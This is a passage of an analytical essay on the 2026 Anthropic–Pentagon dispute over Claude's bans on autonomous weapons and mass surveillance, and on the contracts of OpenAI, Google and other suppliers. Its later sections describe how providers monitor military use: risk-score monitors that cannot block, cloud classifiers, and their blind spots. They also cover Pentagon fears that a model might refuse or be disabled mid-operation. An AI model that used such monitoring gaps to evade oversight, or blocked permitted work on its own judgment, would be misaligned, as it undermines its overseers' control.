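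This argument is about current models, so better test results could in principle answer it. However, the district court mentions Anthropic's training and testing without giving an error rate or a standard that Claude would have to meet. The Pentagon had its own evidence about reliability, because it and outside cloud providers tested each Claude model before deployment with prompts that imitated real tasks. The Pentagon could argue that the military should decide how reliable a weapon needs to be. Anthropic's best reply is that a developer knows more about how its model fails, and that a test can easily miss situations its designers did not think of.

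The case against mass surveillance was mainly about the law. Amodei argued that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency might lawfully hold records of where millions of phones have been, what their owners have bought and whom they contact. Human analysts could study only a small number of suspects closely, but a capable model could combine the records into a profile of every person in them, without the agency collecting anything new. A law that regulates how an agency obtains each record may place few limits on what the agency learns by combining them.

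Anthropic was worried about reliability here too, because Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A more reliable model would remove only that concern, and it would make the lawful profiling of millions of people easier.

Anthropic argued that the law allowed too much surveillance, so a promise to obey the law did not address its concern. If Anthropic was right about the law, an "all lawful uses" clause would permit the uses that worried it. Congress could pass a law to prohibit those uses, but until then Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit them.

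Amodei's objections went beyond these two arguments. In a January 2026 essay, he called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons as possible routes to "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic later told the court that giving up the two restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values". The company might therefore have kept its ban on autonomous warfare even if a model had passed every reliability test.

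### The Pentagon's arguments

The Pentagon first replied that it did not intend to do either. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* cites a February statement to that effect by Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who also said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal.

The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". If the term refers to something illegal, as in Parnell's statement, a Pentagon lawyer could accept the promise and still approve using a model to analyze lawfully obtained records. Anthropic used the term more broadly, so Parnell's assurance could be sincere and still leave out the case that concerned Anthropic most. A statement of present intentions also does not bind a later secretary, as a contract term would for the life of the contract.

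Even if the Pentagon intended neither use, it had a practical reason for refusing to forbid them, according to the official who spoke to Axios. The official said there is a large "gray area" around both categories, and that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses or if Claude might unexpectedly block some of them.

The vehicle request shows that the gray area exists. If Claude's list of coordinates reached an autonomous weapon, it would be unclear from the words "lethal autonomous warfare" whether Claude's part in the attack was forbidden. An unsure officer might avoid a permitted use for fear of breaching the contract. The two sides did trade drafts, and more precise wording could reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

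What counts as "lawful" can also be unclear, since government lawyers often disagree about what a statute allows. In practice, the Pentagon's and Anthropic's terms differ in who resolves the doubt. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon judges its own conduct first, much as each state does under the Biological Weapons Convention. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could dispute the Pentagon's reading and claim a breach of contract.

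The Pentagon argued on principle that no supplier should have that kind of power over military operations. Hegseth called it a "veto", and Michael objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they did not choose Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when a supplier it cannot do without keeps control over lawful uses.

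Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic had no veto in the usual sense of stopping a particular decision, because it could not switch Claude off on classified networks. Its terms excluded two kinds of use in advance, and the Pentagon remained free to buy a model without those restrictions.

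That freedom was limited in early 2026. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. The official quoted by Axios conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. A supplier's restriction limits a customer more when no other supplier is available. This supports the Pentagon's wish for more suppliers, but it does not show that the two restrictions had obstructed anything, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no operation they had obstructed.

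### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth and Amodei met in Washington on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave the court an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. In her account, he did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

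At the end of the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

The district court found the threats inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They can be reconciled, since a customer that depends heavily on one supplier may want either to compel that supplier or to get rid of it. But dependence alone does not suggest that the supplier would sabotage its product, as the Pentagon soon claimed Anthropic might.

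Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

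A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over operations, but required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

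Michael wrote the risk analysis on March 2, the first business day after Hegseth's order, while still the chief negotiator. In the four-page memo, he said the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, demanded an approval role in operations, became hostile in the press and, finally, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3.

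The memo's complaint about the press applied to both sides. Amodei published an essay, gave an interview to the *New York Times* and announced his refusal in public. But a senior administration official told Axios that the Pentagon might cut Anthropic off, and Amodei had complained in the emails about officials' public remarks. The private exchanges stayed polite. Amodei reportedly told staff in an internal message on February 27 that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said was "just straight up lies". The news site The Information published the message on March 4. The government later cited it in court, but the March 3 determination does not mention it.

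On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day, Anthropic received the designation letter, dated March 3 and effective immediately, along with a second designation under a different law. The notices did not explain the factual basis for the designations, and Anthropic saw Michael's memo only after it had sued.

Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memo of two days earlier, which called Anthropic a "hostile party." The government argued that the continuing talks showed its dispute was over the contract, not Anthropic's public statements. That is plausible, but the talks also suggest that Michael still considered Anthropic an acceptable supplier on the right terms. The court does not describe the wording the two men had nearly agreed on, so it is unclear whether either side had changed its position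 on the two restrictions.

### Whether Anthropic asked to approve exceptions

Michael's claim about an "approval role in the operational decision chain" was serious because such a role could mean that a commander had to ask the supplier for permission during an operation. A ban on two uses leaves the commander free to decide everything else.

His memo did not say what the claim was based on. In a sworn statement on March 24, Michael traced it to a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic denies ever saying that it wanted "any sort of approval role" in the Pentagon's decisions.

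These accounts do not necessarily contradict each other. Even in Michael's version, the call would have been needed only for a use that the contract prohibited. Anthropic would have seen an offer to consider exceptions as making an absolute ban more flexible, while the Pentagon could have heard it as a rule that officers must telephone a company in an emergency. Anthropic's denial that it had an approval role is compatible with its having made a remark about exceptions.

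The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operational decisions beyond the two restrictions, but it did not find that Michael had invented the December conversation. The order cites no recording or notes from the meeting, and Michael's explanation dates from more than three months later, when both sides were in court. On this evidence, the memo exaggerated what Michael later described, since a procedure for exceptions to a ban is much narrower than a general role in the chain of decisions.

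Still, Michael had identified a real problem with exceptions. If a supplier can grant them, someone has to decide how quickly it must respond and what happens if it doesn't. Agreeing on exceptions in advance would remove the need to ask, but the negotiators would have to foresee the emergency.

### What an executive asked about the Venezuela raid

The other disputed event followed the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was used in the raid. The official thought the way the Anthropic executive asked suggested that the company might disapprove because people had been shot.

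Anthropic's spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The day before the February meeting, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) reported that questions about the raid had made the Pentagon worry that Anthropic did not support its aims.

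By March, Michael was citing the incident as a reason to fear sabotage. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use "clearly permitted" under their own terms, which raised doubts about whether they would disable their software. In a later statement, he described the incident as a comment from an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software.

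The court record does not establish what the executive said. The district court notes that the question could have been about whether Claude could do the task, whether the operation was moral or legal, or something else. The difference matters because asking how well a model performed is ordinary product support, whereas a developer that asks whether a raid was justified is judging its customer. The order quotes neither the message nor any account from the Palantir executive, so the Pentagon's version appears to be at least second-hand.

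Anthropic's denial also has a weakness. According to the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. But the company had given the court news reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Those reports are hard to reconcile with a claim that the conversation was purely technical, although submitting them does not mean Anthropic accepted everything in them.

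Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done after the incident to stop or limit the use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government does not dispute that he said so. The incident may explain why officials lost trust in the company, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would disable a model during an operation.

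Anthropic may also have asked Palantir simply because it could not see how the military used Claude and had few other ways to find out. In the Pentagon's account, the question itself was evidence against Anthropic.

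## What the 2026 contracts permit and forbid

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, published two paragraphs of the contract the next day, and added two sentences on March 2. The company summarised the terms as three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two closely resemble the restrictions the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, called this "perplexing". Most of the contract's clauses forbid less than the red lines do, which largely explains why the Pentagon accepted them.

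Much of the contract is still secret. Biddle obtained a version dated February 27 in which the government had blacked out everything under the heading "System Oversight". The Intercept found that the government had also blacked out the text on testing and refining OpenAI's models for national security work. The hidden passages could strengthen or weaken the published limits, so any reading of the contract is provisional.

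A contract that permits all lawful uses already excludes illegal ones. Any further clause adds a limit only if it forbids something the law allows.

### The clauses on weapons

The first published sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as each use fits the Pentagon's operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, so they are unlikely to stop it from doing what it wants. The protocols could add limits beyond the law, but the published text does not identify them, so on its own this sentence forbids only what is already illegal.

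In the next sentence, the Pentagon promises not to let the model "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no existing rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the model may direct it. The same condition applies to OpenAI's third red line. The contract bars the model from taking over "other high-stakes decisions" only if existing rules require a person to approve them.

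The third sentence requires rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and cites a Pentagon directive that already demands it.

These sentences do add to existing law by making a breach of the Pentagon's internal policy, normally a matter for the Pentagon alone, a breach of contract as well. OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement, though the Pentagon would still have written the policy used to judge whether a breach occurred.

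OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told Biddle that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, including no use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". His description leaves out the published clause's exception for weapons that may lawfully operate without human control, though an unpublished clause might remove that exception.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous Astral Codex Ten post written in consultation with a national security law expert, says that no US statute specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

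The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government has called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary by weapon, type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Published decisions might have clarified the term over time, but DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it has applied the directive.

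The directive allows autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets after activation, so human judgment in this sense does not require a person to approve each target. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then launching a weapon that finds the individual targets itself. The weapon must stay within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also lists requirements that support the operator's judgment, such as training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

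Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. One of the three at the development stage is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

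OpenAI's clause applies where policy requires "human control", but the directive requires human judgment and never uses that phrase. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive does not trigger the clause. OpenAI could reply that the clause must refer to this directive, since the next sentence cites it, and that both parties had in mind a weapon without appropriate human judgment. OpenAI's argument is stronger, but even if it won, the model could still direct any autonomous weapon that the three officials had approved.

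### Whether the contract freezes today's rules

Some people worried that the government could change its policies. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits on its models.

The published text supports this claim for only one sentence, the testing requirement, which cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023. That is good evidence that the parties meant that version. The more important sentence, on human control, has no date and refers to whatever law, regulation or policy "requires". The surveillance clauses mention the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), but the years are part of the laws' names. Congress has amended both many times, and nobody thinks the contract brings back the 1978 text.

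According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company had intended "all lawful use" to mean the law at the time of signing. An expert its writers consulted considered that reading highly unusual. Neither the writers nor the expert is named, so their authority is hard to judge, but anyone can check their argument against the text. The best support for OpenAI's reading would be a definition elsewhere in the contract, or evidence that the Pentagon shared OpenAI's intention when it signed.

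On June 5, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on the use of AI in national security, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

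If a new version weakened the testing rules, OpenAI could argue that its contract still required the 2023 standard. But the contract's sentence on human judgment gives no date, so if the new version weakened those rules, the contract would probably follow it and permit more than it did in February.

### A model in the cloud and a weapon in the field

OpenAI also argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because it keeps the model off the device. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an unnamed Google DeepMind researcher gave this some support, saying that current language models are too large and slow to put inside something like a drone.

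A language model could choose targets without being on the drone. Suppose a drone has simple software that lets it fly to a set of coordinates and strike the vehicle there. The drone sends images over a network to a model in a data centre. The model lists and ranks the vehicles, and another program sends the coordinates of the top-ranked vehicle back to the drone, which attacks. No person has chosen or approved the target. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point by comparing a cloud model to a human pilot who steers a drone remotely.

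Cloud-only deployment makes some autonomous weapons impractical, because an enemy could jam the connection and a delay of a few seconds might let a moving truck escape. It does much less to prevent an attack on a parked truck, because the drone needs to receive only one short message.

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention where the computer is, but it is not clear whether a model in a data centre counts as part of the weapon. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a general-purpose model that is also used for tasks such as counting stranded cars does not look much like a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition.

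Under the current text, if the model, network and drone form one weapon system, the directive requires senior review unless an exemption or waiver applies. If only the drone counts as the weapon, the Pentagon could describe the model as an analysis tool, and OpenAI's clause might not cover the model's choice of target. OpenAI says its own classifiers and security-cleared staff provide further protection, but these enforce a limit and do not settle what the contract forbids.

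### Surveillance under the February text

The February clauses on surveillance also rely mainly on existing law. Any handling of "private information" for intelligence must comply with the Fourth Amendment (which protects people from unreasonable searches), several named laws and orders, and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons, a term that covers citizens, permanent residents, and often American companies. It may use the system for domestic law enforcement only as the law permits.

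"Unconstrained" sets a very low standard, since almost every surveillance programme has some rules. The US government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years, for part of that time under a legal framework with court supervision. A lawyer could plausibly call that programme constrained, even though it covered much of the country.

The named laws also allow what officials call incidental collection, in which an agency targeting foreigners abroad picks up messages from Americans who communicate with them. According to Laperruque, Section 702 of FISA lets the government collect the communications of thousands and potentially millions of Americans without a warrant. Executive Order 12333, which OpenAI's contract also cites, has supported other programmes that collected data on millions of people. The government may not deliberately aim these programmes at Americans, but it can keep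 and search much of the data they collect.

Purchased data was the larger gap, because brokers sell the kind of location and shopping records that had worried Anthropic. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that US law does not prohibit agencies from buying such records and having AI analyse them, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance. The February text did not clearly prevent this either, because it covered only "private information", which left out data that anyone could buy (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

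The law on location records is less certain than Jain's remark suggests. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking it can buy similar records without a warrant, and no independent court has ruled on the purchases. Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, the government's own lawyers could therefore decide whether the use is allowed, based on an untested legal opinion.

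### The March 2 addition

Within days, OpenAI went back to the Pentagon to seek stronger wording. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the rush to sign had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

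The first new sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this restriction prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

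The clause on purchased data is where the published contract most clearly goes beyond existing law. If an officer buys phone records to follow particular Americans and uses the model to reconstruct their movements, the purchase may be lawful, but the contract forbids that use of the model. The words about purchased data would add almost nothing if "consistent with applicable laws" reduced the promise to another ban on illegal surveillance, as a sceptic could argue, and courts generally avoid readings that make a clause pointless.

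The addition also omits the word "mass". OpenAI's red line and Anthropic's restriction both concern mass surveillance, and neither company has published how many people must be surveilled for it to count as "mass". The new wording covers the deliberate tracking of even one American, so in this respect it is stricter than Anthropic's ban.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate," by contrast, narrow the ban on surveilling Americans. EFF, a digital rights group, objects to them because the government has insisted for years that its mass surveillance of Americans is only incidental. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of them were American, the military would have acquired location records on nearly a million Americans and could still say it was not deliberately tracking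 any of them.

The meaning of "surveillance" is also in dispute. Laperruque writes that the government has long applied the word only to collecting data, not to searching data it already has. Astral Codex Ten describes a nearly opposite use of the word "collected", which officials apply to data only once they query it. Either usage could exclude a step that most people would call surveillance.

OpenAI has a good answer to part of this objection, because the March wording expressly covers the "use" of purchased information. Searching a purchased database for one American's movements looks like deliberate tracking even if the purchase was innocent. The objection is harder to answer when a model sorts a whole database for some other purpose and produces profiles of Americans along the way.

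OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the services without a new agreement. This excludes some of the largest buyers and collectors of data, though OpenAI does not quote a contract clause. Laperruque asks whether an excluded agency could have another part of the Pentagon run the model for it, and how the exclusion applies to joint task forces that include intelligence staff. The exclusion may not last. According to The Intercept (2026), an OpenAI staff member said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

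Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he was not confident in the language "at all". Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, so he is not a neutral critic. But he pointed out that excluding agencies such as the NGA would seem to keep the model out of urgent intelligence analysis in the Iran war. That gives the Pentagon a reason to ask for the new agreement.

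### Five cases under three sets of terms

The four uses of the vehicle request can show how much these clauses differ in practice. A fifth case tests the surveillance terms. In it, a Pentagon office buys location records from a broker and uses a model to combine them into a history of where several million Americans sleep, work and worship.

The table is based on a literal reading of each text and on the assumption that the Pentagon is the customer or is helping the relief agency. "Bare clause" means a contract that permits all lawful uses and adds no other limits.

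| Use | OpenAI's published text | Anthropic's two restrictions | Bare "all lawful uses" clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find stranded cars after a flood | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Report on traffic at a foreign port | Permitted, but an intelligence agency would need a new agreement | Permitted | Permitted |
| List vehicles for an officer who picks a truck and approves a strike | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if the strike obeys the law of war |
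| Pass coordinates to an autonomous weapon with no human choice of target | Forbidden only where law or policy requires human control | Probably forbidden if the weapon is lethal, though the model's indirect part leaves some doubt | Permitted if the weapon and the attack are lawful |
| Combine purchased location records on millions of Americans | Forbidden since March 2 if the tracking is deliberate; unclear if it is incidental | Forbidden as mass surveillance | Probably permitted on the government's view of the law, which no court has tested |

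All three sets of terms allow the model to help choose a target for a lethal strike as long as a person makes the decision. None of them protects foreigners from surveillance. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that "everyday people and civilians in conflict zones" would be the biggest losers, according to TechRadar.

The third case also depends on how much the officer really decides. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose users spent less than a minute on each target and described themselves as a "stamp of approval". Neither the published OpenAI text nor Anthropic's restrictions, as the court record describes them, sets a minimum review time. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress for a "five-second rule" to prevent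 such rubber-stamping. A fixed minimum is easy to apply, but five seconds is very little time to check a strike.

In the fourth case, OpenAI and Anthropic differ because they mean different things by "autonomous". Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* describes Anthropic's earlier contract as excluding autonomous weapons without a human in the kill chain. That rule would apply even if senior officials had approved the weapon, whereas OpenAI's would not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions are now part of the public dispute. They were written for weapons, but companies now apply them to a model that may only supply a list.

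Each company's surveillance ban can leave out conduct that the other's covers. OpenAI's terms would forbid an officer from tracking 40 protest organisers through purchased data, but tracking 40 people may not count as "mass" surveillance under Anthropic's. If the Pentagon bought a foreign app's records and profiled a million Americans who happened to be in them, Anthropic's ban would be easier to apply, because OpenAI would first have to show that the tracking was deliberate.

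### Google's reported terms

Google signed its own agreement for classified work on April 27, 2026. According to a Pentagon official and a company spokesperson cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google amended its existing contract and would provide access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. A source confirmed to Axios that the deal allows "all lawful use". Google has not published the wording, and public knowledge of it comes mainly from the news site The Information.

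According to The Jerusalem Post, the parties agree that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" either "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (including target selection)". The reported text adds the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

Part of this clause is worded more broadly than OpenAI's. It mentions target selection, so it would seem to cover a model that picks a truck and sends its coordinates to a drone. It also doesn't depend on whether an existing policy requires human control. But in a contract, "should not" usually expresses a recommendation, while "shall not" or "will not" would create a duty. It is also unclear whether the final qualification applies to both uses. If it does, the clause does not even recommend against mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody exercises appropriate oversight.

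Other reported terms weaken the clause further. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safeguards. If so, OpenAI could refuse a lawful request that crossed one of its red lines, while Google might have to remove a filter that blocked the same request.

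Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. He cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, dismissed its limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

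Google's spokesperson told Axios that the company still supported a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The statement gives Google's view of what the Pentagon should do, but doesn't address the critics' point that the Pentagon has no duty to do it.

Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand. A similar protest in 2018 ended Google's part in Project Maven. This time the company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military and kept the contract.

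### xAI and the remaining suppliers

Less is public about the other agreements. Nolan reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar "any lawful purpose" language, and techyes also lists the startup Reflection among the companies that may supply classified networks. These reports quote no restrictions on weapons or surveillance. The suppliers may have negotiated some in private, but the Pentagon's general policy since January has been to insist on terms without such restrictions.

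Biddle found no section on oversight in the papers the government released for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence about the classified deals, because the government had released OpenAI's classified contract but not yet the other companies' equivalents. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, sees a contradiction between the labs' red lines and their earlier agreements to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The red lines and the agreements may be compatible, since an autonomous system can be an unarmed truck or a program that sorts supply orders. Outsiders can't tell which kind the companies agreed to build because so much of the text is blacked out.

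A supplier that accepted broad terms may find it hard to tighten them later. The June memorandum also directed agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

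## How providers can enforce limits on a military customer

The Pentagon may follow a contract clause simply because it agreed to it. If it breaks the clause, the provider must know about the breach before it can object, and its ability to detect breaches depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

A provider's rule also has to bind whoever is using the model. OpenAI still banned military use in 2023, but several employees have since said that the Pentagon was using its models then, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and offered it through its Azure cloud, where OpenAI's policies did not apply. The Pentagon could use the models as a Microsoft customer without breaking the ban, which covered only OpenAI's own customers. Anthropic closed this gap by having its platform partners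 agree to its usage policy, but it had very few ways to check how its models were then used.

### Claude on classified networks

Once Anthropic hands over the finished model, it cannot read the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The deployed model also does not change with use, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It would have to train a replacement, and the Pentagon would have to agree to install it.

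On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but it cannot block or change an answer, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. If anyone reads them, it is the Pentagon or a contractor, so the organisation that committed a breach would hold the best evidence of it.

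The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could learn of a forbidden use only if somebody told the company or a journalist reported it. It could then complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model, but it could not stop a use already under way.

Most of these facts come from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had reason to stress how little it could do, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. But the government did not rebut the declaration, and its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of how the Pentagon tests new models. The government also dropped its argument that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it did not claim that its own audit for software intrusions had found anything. The declaration is good evidence, but it is one side's account rather than an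 outside inspection of the systems.

In his March memo, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, or that the model might "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. Neither is possible with a static model that Anthropic cannot access. For the same reason, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two bans.

### OpenAI's cloud arrangement

OpenAI presented its February agreement as an improvement on this. It said that other AI companies had reduced their guardrails for national security work and "relied primarily on usage policies", whereas OpenAI would run the model itself in the cloud and use its own classifiers. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers would work with the government, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar use of overlapping safeguards in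 the company's other work, with blocking and monitoring as parts of a "defense in depth".

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement gives it much more control than Anthropic had. Suppose an officer pastes in purchased phone records and asks the model to reconstruct the movements of 40 protest organisers. Claude Gov might record a high risk score that Anthropic would never see. Under OpenAI's arrangement, a classifier could block the request, and an OpenAI employee with security clearance could ask the Pentagon about it. If the classifier missed the request, OpenAI could update the classifier without training and delivering a new model.

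OpenAI also says that this architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". That claim is too strong, because a classifier can check prompts and answers but not what people do with an answer afterwards. For example, even if OpenAI could confirm that nobody asked its model to fly a drone into a truck, it could not confirm in the same way that nobody passed the model's list of trucks to a drone.

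The role of the cleared staff is also vague. They could hardly approve every prompt, so they presumably help set up the system and review some of the alerts. If an employee saw a breach on a classified network, secrecy rules would prevent them from describing it in public or to a colleague without clearance, so any dispute would probably stay between the company and the Pentagon.

Outsiders have confirmed very little of this because the government blacked out the oversight section in the copy of the contract that Biddle obtained. In its own account, OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers and does not explain what happens if the Pentagon objects to a block.

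The disputed document defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates", a phrase OpenAI says it rejected. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That may go too far, since a classifier can still monitor a model that seldom refuses. Some loosening is also unavoidable. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, although choosing targets can be lawful work for an army. OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon models with "guardrails off", but it has not said which refusals remain.

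| | Claude on classified systems | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The Pentagon or a contractor | OpenAI, in the cloud |
| What the supplier can detect | Nothing directly, since it sees neither prompts nor risk scores | Suspicious prompts and answers, but not how people use an answer |
| What it can stop during use | Nothing | Requests that its classifiers block |
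| What it can change after delivery | Nothing, unless the Pentagon accepts a new model | Its classifiers |
| Last resort | A contract claim or refusing further supply | Ending the contract |
| Basis for these claims | An undisputed declaration by an Anthropic executive | The company's own description |

Threatening to end the contract is less effective against a government than against a company, because a government might not let a supplier leave at once, even if the supplier discovers a serious breach. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for months while he was cutting the company off.

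### Refusals that come from training

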